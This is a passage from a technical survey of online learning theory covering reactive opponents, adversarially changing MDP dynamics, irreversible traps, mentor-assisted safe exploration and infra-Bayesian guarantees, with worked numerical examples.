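Without resets, a learner may also face an environment whose reactions it can't model. It can then judge a policy only by following it for a while. This is the subject of de Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*. Their experts are strategies for a repeated game, and their Strategic Experts Algorithm follows one expert at a time for a whole phase:

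1. In phase i, the learner explores with probability 1/i by picking an expert at random. Otherwise it picks the expert with the highest recorded average reward.
2. It follows this expert for n rounds, where n is the number of times it has now picked that expert.
3. It updates the expert's average reward over all the rounds in which it followed that expert.

The phases grow longer, so the opponent's reaction to the previous expert makes up less and less of each average. The block method for policy regret uses the same idea with blocks of fixed length.

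For example, suppose the learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat with two experts, "always cooperate" and "always defect", and starts by defecting. Its first phase of cooperation lasts one round and earns 0, because the opponent copies the learner's previous defection. The next phase of cooperation earns 0 and 3, and the one after that earns 0, 3 and 3. The average for cooperation is now 1.5, which is higher than the average for defection once the learner has defected for more than 24 rounds. After that, the learner cooperates in every phase except for rare explorations.

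Reaching that point can take a long time, because the learner explores less and less often and only half of its explorations try cooperation. The expected number of attempts at cooperation reaches three after about 616 phases, which would contain about 190,000 rounds if the learner defected in nearly every round. De Farias and Megiddo's theorems concern only the long run and give no rate. They analyse other schedules, such as exploring at a constant rate, in a later paper, *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (2004).

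Against any opponent, the algorithm's long-run average reward is at least as high as each expert's average *in the rounds when the learner followed that expert*. This doesn't show what an expert would have earned if the learner had followed it throughout. But it does ensure that if one of the experts is a no-regret learner such as Hedge, the average reward is at least what the learner could guarantee against a hostile opponent.

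The stronger guarantee is that the learner does as well in the long run as if it had followed the best expert from the start. This requires a *flexible* opponent, meaning that the average reward from following an expert converges to a value that doesn't depend on what happened before. Opponents with finite memory are flexible if their interaction with each expert always ends up in the same recurring set of situations. An opponent who never forgives a defection is not flexible.

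De Farias and Megiddo use a game of matching pennies to show that some such condition is necessary. The opponent has a secret string of, say, 20 heads and tails, and chooses its first 20 moves by tossing a fair coin. If the learner's first 20 moves match the string, the opponent plays tails forever, and the learner can win every later round. Otherwise the opponent keeps tossing the coin. One expert recommends the secret string, but the learner doesn't know which expert that is, so its chance of matching the string on its only attempt is about one in a million.

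Online MDPs are easier because a learner that knows the dynamics can evaluate policies without following them. Even-Dar and colleagues note that de Farias and Megiddo's algorithm would take exponential time and memory in this setting.

### When the dynamics change too

In all the methods for online MDPs so far, only the losses can change. If an adversary can also change the dynamics between episodes, the proof for running one expert algorithm in each state fails at step 3, because a competing policy may visit a state often in one episode and never in the next. The gaps no longer have fixed weights, so low regret in every state doesn't imply low regret overall.

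If the learner sees the new dynamics after each episode, Hedge on the full list of policies still has the same regret bound. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, prove that this bound is the best possible up to a constant factor. In their proof, the adversary assigns a separate block of episodes to each pair of a state and a step in the first half of the episode. Within a block, every path leads to the chosen state at the chosen step, and the learner's action there determines the loss for the second half. The learner therefore faces about SH/2 expert problems, and what it learns in one doesn't help with the others.

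The difficulty is computation. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) uses exponential weights on policies for this problem, but it has to keep a weight for every policy. Even-Dar and colleagues had already shown in *Experts in a Markov Decision Process* (2004) that the problem becomes computationally hard once the dynamics change. In *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022), Liu, Wang and Jin cite a later result that it is at least as hard as learning parity with noise, a standard problem with no known efficient algorithm.

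When the learner sees only its own path, even unlimited computing power isn't enough. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, proved this with a construction like a combination lock. Schlisselberg and colleagues give a simple version:

1. A secret code gives the right action for each of the H steps. At each step the learner is in one of two states, one good and one bad.
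2. It stays in the good state as long as it follows the code. After one wrong action, it is in the bad state for the rest of the episode.
3. The adversary tosses a coin for every step of every episode to decide which of the two states is the good one. The learner sees its state but can't tell whether it is good or bad.
4. Only the loss at the end gives any information. It is slightly lower on average if the learner entered the whole code correctly.

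The learner gets no credit for a partly correct code, so it has to treat each of the A^H codes as a separate arm. Tian and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret of order √(2^H T) or T, whichever is smaller. With 30 steps, regret can grow in proportion to T for about the first billion episodes. The adversary here only tosses coins and never reacts to the learner. When opponents react, the learner also has to deal with policy regret, and Nguyen-Tang and Arora need strong assumptions about the opponent to handle it.

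In the game that Tian and colleagues study, an opponent controls the dynamics through moves that the learner can't see. Liu and colleagues show that learning can be hard even when the learner sees the moves. An opponent who always uses the same strategy but remembers the whole episode can imitate any environment with hidden states. It works out the probabilities of the next observation from the history and chooses its move accordingly. Learning to play well against it is as hard as learning to act in such an environment, which can take exponentially many episodes. An opponent without memory who picks one of H strategies at random in each episode can cause a similar problem, because the learner doesn't know which strategy it is facing.

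If the opponent reveals its whole strategy after each episode, the learner can estimate how policies it didn't play would have done. Liu and colleagues then achieve regret of order √T against the best Markov policy, which depends only on the current state and step. But they also prove that achieving regret that grows more slowly than T is computationally hard, even if the learner knows the game and the opponent picks its strategies at random from a small set known to the learner.

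### The price of full generality

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found the best possible rate when the dynamics can change arbitrarily and the learner competes with policies that remember earlier steps in the episode. In a fixed MDP, memory doesn't help because the current state contains everything that matters. When the dynamics change, earlier steps can reveal which dynamics the learner is facing. Suppose the floor is icy in some episodes and dry in others. A robot that slipped at step 2 should slow down at step 7, but a Markov policy can't take the slip into account if the robot's state at step 7 is the same either way.

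Their algorithm has regret of order √((SA)^H T), and they prove a matching lower bound. The average regret therefore tends to zero, but very slowly. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, (SA)^H is 50^10, or about 10^17, which is the number of different histories an episode can have. The bound is uninformative until the number of episodes exceeds this, which would take about 3,100 years at a million episodes per second.

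Schlisselberg and colleagues find that the best rate against Markov policies alone is about √(S A^H T), ignoring factors of H and logarithms. In the example, S A^H is about 10^8, so competing with these simpler policies reduces the number of episodes by a factor of a billion. Their algorithm is a version of Exp4, with policies as experts and sequences of actions as arms, of which the example has only 5^10, or about 10 million. The loss in one episode is also the loss of every policy that would have chosen the same actions in the states the learner visited.

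Long plans are still out of reach, because the number of action sequences multiplies by A with every extra step. Two kinds of restriction on the adversary help:

- Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, measure the total amount C by which the dynamics depart from a fixed model. They achieve regret of order √T + C, ignoring other factors. Those factors can be very large, however. Their theorem for a learner that knows C multiplies it by HS⁴A, which is 5 billion when S counts the example's 100 states.
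- Schlisselberg and colleagues let the dynamics change arbitrarily, but only at Λ fixed steps of each episode, such as the step at which a message passes through one vulnerable router. If these steps are consecutive, the regret against Markov policies is of order H√(S³A^(Λ+1) T), plus smaller terms. With one such step in the example, the bound becomes useful after a few hundred thousand episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the learner doesn't know which steps are vulnerable, the rate rises from √T to T^(2/3).

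The second approach suits an environment with a known weak point. Jin and colleagues' bound is useless there, because a large change at even one step in every episode makes C grow in proportion to T.

### Competing with the value of the game

Tian and colleagues compare the learner with a weaker benchmark instead of restricting the opponent. The *minimax value* of a zero-sum game is the highest expected reward a player can guarantee against any opponent. They define regret as T times this value, minus the learner's total expected reward. The best fixed policy in hindsight always earns at least the minimax value, so this regret is never larger than regret against that policy.

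Their algorithm keeps this regret to order T^(2/3), ignoring other factors, even though the learner never sees the opponent's moves and so can't learn the dynamics. As in Even-Dar and colleagues' method, each state has its own exponential-weights algorithm over the actions. The learner scores an action by its immediate reward plus an estimate of the value of the next state. The estimate is optimistic so that the learner visits states it knows little about. The bound doesn't depend on how many moves the opponent has. Ten opponents with five moves each have about 10 million combinations of moves, and an algorithm that had to learn the effect of each one would need far more data.

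A learner can meet the weaker benchmark without taking advantage of an opponent's mistakes. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock in the first half of the games and paper in the second. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the minimax value is 0, and a learner that plays each move a third of the time scores 0 on average. Over 10,000 games, always playing paper would score 5,000, and Hedge guarantees an expected score of at least about 4,850.

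The benchmark also leaves out what a learner could gain from a cooperative opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a learner that always defects against tit-for-tat meets the benchmark. If a hostile opponent could lead the learner into a state from which it never earns anything, the minimax value may be close to zero, and then nearly any behaviour meets the benchmark, even if the actual opponent is harmless.

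## Why can no learner guarantee low regret when mistakes are irreversible?

The regret bounds for planning rely on resets, or on an environment in which the effects of past actions fade. Without either, one wrong action can permanently reduce the learner's reward. A trap is a state from which the learner can never recover good performance, and two very simple environments with traps are enough to show that no learner can guarantee low regret.

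### Two doors

A learner must choose between two doors. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 in every round, and the other to a room that gives no reward. The learner can never leave the room it enters. In environment 1 the left door leads to the rewarding room, and in environment 2 the right door does. Regret is the best policy's total reward minus the learner's.

1. The learner has seen nothing when it chooses, so it goes left with the same probability p in both environments.
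2. In environment 1, the best policy earns T over T rounds and the learner earns pT on average. Its regret is (1 − p)T.
3. In environment 2, the learner earns (1 − p)T on average, so its regret is pT.
4. The two regrets add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more.

Tossing a fair coin gives an expected regret of T/2 in both environments, or 5,000 over 10,000 rounds, and no learner can guarantee less. Randomizing helped in Cover's example because the learner got a new choice and more evidence each round. Here the evidence arrives after the only choice that matters. Realizability doesn't help either. The learner knows that one of two models is true and could work out which from its first mistake, but it can't recover from that mistake.

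Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces the example to a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a version in which the agent starts in a good state and one of its two actions ends all reward. Kosoy adds that algorithms with low regret in sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

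By the same construction, no learner can guarantee low policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory. If the learner's first action fixes all its losses, as the choice of door does, its policy regret is at least T/2 against one of two such adversaries.

Even an irreversible effect much milder than a trap can rule out regret that grows more slowly than T. *Influential Bandits* (Sato and Ito, 2025) studies a bandit problem in which choosing an option permanently changes the losses of all the options. In its example, each use of option 1 adds ½ to all later losses of option 2, while each use of option 2 adds only ¼ to them. The best plan is to use option 2 in every round. A learner that begins with option 1 loses about ¼ more than this plan in every later round, even if it never uses option 1 again. The learner has no information about the losses when it makes its first choice, so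 it can't avoid this risk.

### What the ways out give up

The most common solution is to assume that the learner can get from any state to any other. It can then undo any mistake, so it loses only time by exploring. Leike uses a weaker condition called recoverability. Suppose one agent follows the best policy from the start, while another follows the worst policy for t rounds and then switches to the best one. The environment is recoverable if the gap between their expected rewards after round t shrinks to zero as t grows. In the problem with two doors, the gap never shrinks from its maximum.

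Assuming that every mistake is recoverable is riskier than most simplifying assumptions. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, compare it with the assumption that noise is normally distributed. An algorithm that assumes normal noise often does only slightly worse with real noise, but one that assumes it can recover from everything may fail catastrophically in a world with traps, because it ignores the possibility of permanent failure.

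Resets work for games and simulations. Kosoy gives controlling a spaceship and performing surgery as examples of tasks without resets, when no simulation captures every detail of the real task. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, add that a sufficiently general agent will meet situations after training that no laboratory prepared it for.

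#### Judging the learner from where it stands

Another approach is to set a weaker standard, as Lattimore and Hutter did in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). The value of a policy is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, the gap between its value and the best value still attainable from its current position tends to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time tends to zero.

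A trapped agent counts as asymptotically optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives the example of an agent that destroys itself in the first round and receives no reward after that, whatever it does. It qualifies because no policy could do better from its position.

The standard also pushes agents into traps. Cohen and colleagues prove this for agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in every environment that a computer program could simulate. They assume that the true environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever. The argument runs as follows:

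1. Suppose the agent gives up on some course of action after n attempts, although chances to try it keep coming.
2. There is another computable environment that matches the true one except that attempt n + 1 brings the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never makes that attempt, so it sees the same things in both environments. In the second one, it keeps missing the maximum reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.
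4. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore tries every course of action again and again. If one of them destroys it with a probability of 1% per attempt, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 1 in 23,000.

The agent can avoid destruction only by losing the means to cause it. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation, and point out that even a pen gives a patient in a mental hospital the means of self-destruction. They prove a slightly weaker version of the theorem for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

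The theorem applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. These agents are idealised, since no computable agent can be asymptotically optimal in all such environments. An agent with a narrower class of models can rule out some dangerous experiments without trying them. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would let a person fly, but never tested the idea. Most people would say this was the right decision, which suggests that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal in a dangerous world.

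#### Trusting a prior

A Bayesian agent can decline to explore because it weighs the danger against the possible gain. If it gives environment 1 a probability of 0.9 in the two-door problem, it goes left and expects a regret of 0.1T, although its regret in environment 2 is still T.

Cohen and colleagues give an example of how such an agent stops exploring. A safe action always gives a reward of ½. A risky one gives 0 before some unknown round and 1 from then on, but with probability ½ that round never comes. Each round's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. At the start, there is a 25% chance that the risky action already gives 1, and trying it once has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe. If the agent tries it in round 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give 1 rises to 102/103. Another attempt then has an expected value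 of at most 0.455, so the agent plays safe from then on and won't find out if the risky action starts giving 1 in round 200.

This caution is reasonable only if the prior is. AIXI can stay with one safe action forever if its prior makes the others look fatal, and Leike shows that a suitable prior can make a Bayesian agent stick to any computable policy, even a poor one. The construction pairs each environment with a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward after the first deviation. If the twins get 99% of the weight, the agent expects at most 1% of the maximum reward from deviating, so it follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. Meanwhile, each environment and its twin predict the same observations, so no evidence can shift weight between them. For example, an agent that must predict a sequence of bits could keep following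 a rule that gets one bit in three right, although random guessing would get half right.

### Delegating to an advisor

In the problem with two doors, the learner can find out what a door leads to only by going through it. In the setting Kosoy calls delegative reinforcement learning, the learner can also get information from an advisor who already knows. In each round, it either acts itself or delegates the action to the advisor. It then sees which state followed and, if it delegated, what the advisor did.

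The agent has a list of N hypotheses. Each one combines an MDP with a description of how the advisor behaves in it. The hypotheses share the same finite sets of states and actions, and the agent knows how much reward each state gives. One hypothesis must be true, and in every hypothesis the advisor must be "sane", which means two things:

- The advisor never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run, so it never enters a trap.
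- In every state, it takes a long-run optimal action with a probability of more than ε.

The second condition is weak. If every action is safe, an advisor that acts uniformly at random is sane as long as ε is less than one divided by the number of actions. An agent that always delegated to it could have regret proportional to the number of rounds. The agent therefore has to learn from the advisor which actions are safe and find out for itself which of them are best.

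Kosoy's algorithm is a cautious form of Thompson sampling:

1. At the start of each interval of rounds, the agent draws a hypothesis, as in ordinary Thompson sampling.
2. In each round, it looks up the best action under that hypothesis. It takes the action only if, under every hypothesis it still considers possible, the advisor might take that action in the current state. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. If this removes the hypothesis it drew, it takes any action that passes the test in step 2 for the rest of the interval, and delegates when there is none.

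The test in step 2 works because a sane advisor never takes a trap action. If the advisor might take an action under every remaining hypothesis, the action is safe under all of them, including the true one if the agent hasn't discarded it. In the two-door problem, a single delegation is enough because the advisor always goes to the good room, so its choice reveals which environment the agent is in.

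Each round's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, so the agent in effect plans over H = 1/(1 − γ) rounds. Its total regret is of order H^(3/4), and with high probability it delegates only about H^(1/4) times. With H equal to 100 million, H^(3/4) is a million and H^(1/4) is 100. However, the factors that depend on the problem are large. With ten hypotheses, five actions, ε = 0.1 and non-fatal errors that lose little reward, the regret bound gives no useful guarantee until H reaches about 70 million, ignoring one unspecified constant.

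A correct model is still necessary, because the list of hypotheses must contain the true environment together with the advisor's true behaviour. Mentee, an agent designed by Cohen and colleagues, removes the restriction to finitely many states and hypotheses. It considers every computable environment and lets a mentor do all the exploring. The more it expects to learn from the mentor's actions, the more likely it is to defer. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring tends to zero. Mentee can't be computed exactly, its guarantee gives no rate of convergence, and the mentor's policy must be in its class of models.

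### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell do not model the environment. In each round the agent sees an input of n numbers, such as a patient's test results, and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who has a fixed policy and says what to do. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its payoffs, and its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality one learns only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

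This objective is much stricter than low average regret. A payoff of 0.999 in every round is only 0.001 below perfect, but after 10,000 rounds the agent's chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 1 in 22,000. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require both the *total* regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to tend to zero as T grows.

The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Under the assumption of *local generalisation*, if the agent uses the mentor's action for input x' on input x, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's own action for x by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. L limits how quickly advice can lose value as the situation changes.

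#### Why similarity isn't enough

Even with this assumption, the goal is impossible in general. For any algorithm whose number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret tends to 1, which means the mentor can be certain to avoid catastrophe while the agent is nearly certain to cause one. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

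The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, while the other is safe at the edges and slightly dangerous in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, knowing the right action in one section gives no information about the right action in the next.

1. The agent's questions cover at most 1,000 sections. In the other 9,000 it has to guess, so it is wrong in about 45% of all rounds.
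2. A wrong action carries an average risk of 0.000025.
3. Over 450,000 wrong actions, the risks add up to about 11. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11), or roughly 1 in 77,000 without rounding.

The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With a million sections, the largest risk in a round would be so small that the agent could guess wrong every time and still have a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

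#### Hedge with questions

The impossibility result relies on allowing the mentor's policy to be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore assume that the policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when there is no risk of catastrophe. It is sufficient for the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some policy in the class is always right. A finite VC dimension is also sufficient if the inputs come from distributions that aren't too concentrated. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination.

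The algorithm runs Hedge with a finite set of policies as its experts. A policy loses 1 when it disagrees with the mentor. For a small number δ, the agent asks the mentor in two cases:

- It asks at random with probability 1/√(δT), so that Hedge has data to learn from.
- It asks whenever the current input is further than δ^(1/n) from every earlier input for which it asked because of this rule and the mentor chose the action that Hedge now recommends.

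Hedge limits the number of wrong actions, and the distance rule limits how much risk each one adds. With n = 1 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, the recommended distance threshold δ is 0.0001. The agent asks the mentor at random in 10% of the rounds, and also whenever the nearest relevant answer is more than δ away. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Hedge disagrees with the mentor about 100 times, and each disagreement adds at most 0.0001L to the risk, for a total of at most about 0.01L. In general, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

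For n = 1, Plaut, Zhu and Russell also give a simpler algorithm with explicit constants. It divides the line into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each and repeats the answer there. Once an interval has been used often enough, the algorithm splits it in two. Suppose the mentor takes one action below some threshold and another above it, inputs lie between 0 and 1, and L = 1. Over a million rounds, with a suitable interval length, the agent asks at most about 158,000 times and its regret is at most 0.004, whatever the order of the inputs. Ordinary online learning can't achieve vanishing average regret on thresholds when an adversary picks the inputs. It is possible here because mistakes on inputs close to the threshold are nearly harmless.

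### From avoiding catastrophe to planning

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the method to MDPs with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start in the same state and each continues from the states its own actions lead to. If the mentor would have entered the good room and the agent enters the bad one, the agent's regret includes the reward it loses in every later round.

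The proof links four problems by three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to the next:

1. **From full feedback to occasional feedback.** The agent takes a standard learning algorithm, asks the mentor at random about k times in T rounds, and runs the algorithm only on those rounds. The bound on its mistakes grows by a factor of T/k. A regret of order √T would be too high for the later steps. But the mentor's policy is in the known class, so some expert predicts the mentor perfectly, and the number of mistakes before this step is of order ln T or less.
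2. **From occasional feedback to avoiding catastrophe.** The agent adds the distance rule, so each mistake costs at most L times the distance threshold.
3. **From avoiding catastrophe to high reward.** The algorithm stays the same. If its total regret in the catastrophe problem is at most R, its regret in the MDP is at most (T + 1)R.

The third step works because the agent never sees payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including one chosen after the fact. The proof can therefore use the probabilities of moving to particular states as payoffs. A wrong action changes these probabilities slightly, and the changes add up to at most R. Being in different states from the mentor therefore lowers the agent's payoff by at most R per round on average, or TR over T rounds. Choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the agent's own states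 lowers it by at most another R in total.

Regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithms. This table gives the rates for a million rounds with all constants set to 1:

| Numbers describing the input (n) | Extra risk of catastrophe (2024 method) | Share of rounds with a question (2024 method) | Average regret in an MDP, and share of rounds with a question (2025 method) |
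|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.28 | 53% | 32% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 53% |

The guarantees weaken quickly because the number of questions needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension. In ten dimensions, the average regret in an MDP falls to 1% only after about 10^44 rounds. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko's 2012 bound for infinite MDPs without traps has the same exponent. Irreversibility therefore doesn't worsen this rate once a mentor is available.

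Kosoy's bound does not depend on dimension in this way because it assumes finitely many states and hypotheses. It also compares the agent with the best policy, while the two methods with a distance rule compare the agent with the mentor and so guarantee only mediocre results if the mentor is mediocre.

### Is a similar situation really similar?

These results rely mainly on local generalisation, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that this assumption can't simply be dropped. Suppose a mentor takes action 1 in one of 10,000 sections of the input range and action 0 everywhere else, and any choice that differs from the mentor's is immediately fatal. This is a very simple policy, with a VC dimension of 2. An agent that asks the mentor 1,000 questions has a 90% chance of never asking in the section that needs action 1. About 100 of a million random inputs fall there, and the agent has no way to know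 that they need a different action.

If the mentor is optimal, the assumption follows from a more familiar one, that the payoff of each action changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. Reusing old advice at a new input then lowers the payoff by at most 2L per unit of distance. For a suboptimal mentor, the assumption has to be made separately, because the mentor may give bad advice at one input and good advice at the next.

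A large L also weakens the guarantee. If an action's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 0.001, L is at least 1,000. With n = 1 and a million rounds, the bound of 0.01L is at least 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound falls to 0.1 only after about 10^12 rounds. This is a serious limitation because real traps often have sharp edges.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues reply that similarity depends on how one describes the situation. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray are usually about equally worrying, but if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a good description would place them far apart. The agent needs only a way to measure how far the current input is from earlier ones, not the description itself. But this requires a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they acknowledge is a major open problem. They also assume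 that the agent sees the whole state. If two mushrooms look the same and only one is poisonous, no measure of distance between their appearances will distinguish them.

### How good must the mentor be?

All these methods need a safe mentor, but they differ in what else they require. Kosoy's advisor must be sane in every state, including those that only the agent's own choices would lead to, which is hard for a person who has never been in such a state. The methods with a distance rule allow a mentor who sometimes causes catastrophes, but then the agent may cause them about as often. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no almost perfectly safe mentor exists.

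Some other methods let a human watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this better than their own approach when the human can recognise danger as it arises, because it interferes less with the agent, but they doubt that the human always can. In a complex environment, a person may never carry out some disastrous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger when the agent begins it. An agent that copies only what its mentor does is protected against this, but it also misses unfamiliar actions that would have been better.

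The agent must also know a class of policies that contains the mentor's. The methods of Plaut and co-authors need no correct model of the world, but they still assume realizability for the mentor's policy. This seems easier to satisfy, since a mentor is only a small part of the world, although nobody has an exact description of how a doctor or a driver decides. The theorems also assume that the mentor's policy is fixed, while a person's policy may change with experience or fatigue.

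Finally, the agent in both papers by Plaut and co-authors learns only from the mentor's answers, even when its own experience would be informative. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give the example of someone who recovers from serious food poisoning and is more careful with food afterwards. An agent that could learn in this way from harm that isn't fatal might need to ask fewer questions, or might manage without a mentor, but their model doesn't include such agents.

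## What do guarantees against a set of environments add?

In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Kosoy and Alexander Appel (writing as "Diffractor") proposed another way to learn without a full model of the world. The learner only needs to consider properties that the true environment might have.

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of environments that share a property. The learner doesn't assign probabilities to the environments in a set. It judges each policy by its expected reward in the environment that is worst for that policy. The highest worst-case reward that any policy can reach is the set's maximin value. If the true environment belongs to one of the learner's sets, the learner should earn nearly that set's maximin value or more in the long run.

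### A sequence with every other bit fixed

Suppose a learner guesses the bits of a sequence one by one, where every other bit is 0 and the rest are arbitrary. Kosoy used an example of this kind in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. A Bayesian learner's hypotheses must give probabilities to all the bits, and the learner can only use hypotheses that it can compute. The learner is therefore certain from the start that some computable process generates the whole sequence, which may be false. A set of environments can instead contain every sequence that has 0s in those positions, whatever the other bits are.

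Suppose that in every environment in the set, the same half of the bits are 0, and the learner knows which ones. A learner that always guesses 0 in those places gets at least half of all the bits right. If the other bits can depend on its current guess, no learner can be sure of more. If the environment must fix each bit before the guess, the learner can guess the other bits by tossing a coin and expect to get 75% of all the bits right. The maximin value, which is the highest expected score a learner can guarantee, therefore depends on which environments the set contains.

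Prediction with expert advice gives the same 75% guarantee. An expert that announces 0 in the fixed places and ½ everywhere else has an absolute loss of ¼ per bit on every such sequence, and Hedge does about as well as that expert.

Bayesian prediction may also work better than Kosoy's argument suggests. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that Solomonoff induction, the idealised Bayesian predictor behind AIXI, learns to predict the regular 0s whatever the other bits are. The essay lists as unsolved the case where the regular bits are 0 only with some fixed probability. Guarantees against a set of environments therefore add little in this example, and help mainly when actions affect what happens next.

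### Comparison with regret

| | Regret against the best expert | Guarantee against a set of environments |
|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | Nothing about where the losses come from | The true environment belongs to at least one of the learner's sets |
| What it guarantees | Nearly the best expert's average loss, on the losses that occurred | Nearly the maximin value of any set that contains the true environment, or better |
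| Actions with consequences | Ignored, because the losses stay fixed | Included, as far as the sets describe them and mistakes are recoverable |

Neither guarantee is always stronger. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two options. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities can change in every round. Always choosing the second option guarantees the maximin value, 0.4.

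Suppose that the first option in fact always pays with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.4. A learner with only this hypothesis can choose the second option in every round. Over 10,000 rounds it earns about 4,000, as guaranteed, but its external regret is about 3,000. A bandit algorithm such as Exp3 would move to the first option. The infra-Bayesian learner would also have to move if it had a second hypothesis, that the first option pays with probability at least 0.7. The guarantee improves as the learner considers more sets.

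The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows the opposite case. Suppose a learner treats every ten rounds as one decision, and one of its hypotheses is that the opponent may start each block with either move but then copies the learner's previous move. Under this hypothesis, cooperating nine times and then defecting earns at least 0 + 8 × 3 + 5 = 29 per block, while always defecting is sure to earn only 10. Against tit-for-tat, a learner with this guarantee must therefore average nearly 29 per block, while a no-regret learner ends up defecting and earns about 10. The higher payoff depends on someone having included the opponent's reaction among the hypotheses.

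### Robust online decision making

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, turn the idea into a general framework with regret bounds. For each action a, a model M gives a set M(a) of probability distributions over outcomes. In each round, the learner takes an action a, sees an outcome and computes its reward, a number between 0 and 1. "Nature" can pick any distribution from M(a), and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far.

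For example, a household robot may predict quite well how a cup will move when pushed, so the set for pushing it contains little more than one distribution. The robot is much less certain how the people in the room will react when it speaks to them, so the set for speaking is large.

If V(M) is the highest expected reward per round that any action guarantees under M, the regret over T rounds is

T × V(M) − the learner's expected total reward,

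for the worst behaviour of nature that M allows. Several models can be true at once, and the learner must have low regret against each of them. Appel and Kosoy don't compare the learner with the best action in hindsight, because Tian and colleagues had shown that this can take a number of episodes exponential in their length. Their benchmark generalises the minimax value that Tian and colleagues used for Markov games.

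With a finite number of actions, a simple method keeps average regret close to zero in the long run. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a learner that plays the action with the best average so far and tries the others less and less often. If some action guarantees 0.6 a round, its average can't stay below 0.6. Nature can make another action look better for a while, but the learner stops favoring it once its average falls below the first action's.

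Appel and Kosoy's algorithm also handles very large sets of actions, such as all the policies for an episode of an MDP. In each round it does three things:

1. It estimates what each action would lead to.
2. It considers every model that its actions would hardly distinguish from this estimate, and calculates how far the model's maximin value exceeds the reward it expects. It chooses the action probabilities that make the largest such gap as small as possible.
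3. It sees the outcome, updates the estimate and drops the models that have disagreed too much with past estimates.

The largest gap in step 2 is called the decision-estimation coefficient. It depends on a distance ε, which sets how close to the estimate a model must be to count fully. Models further away count less, because the learner will soon find out from its actions whether the model or the estimate is wrong. The regret is at most 2T times the coefficient, plus terms for errors in the estimates. As T grows, ε can shrink roughly like 1/√T.

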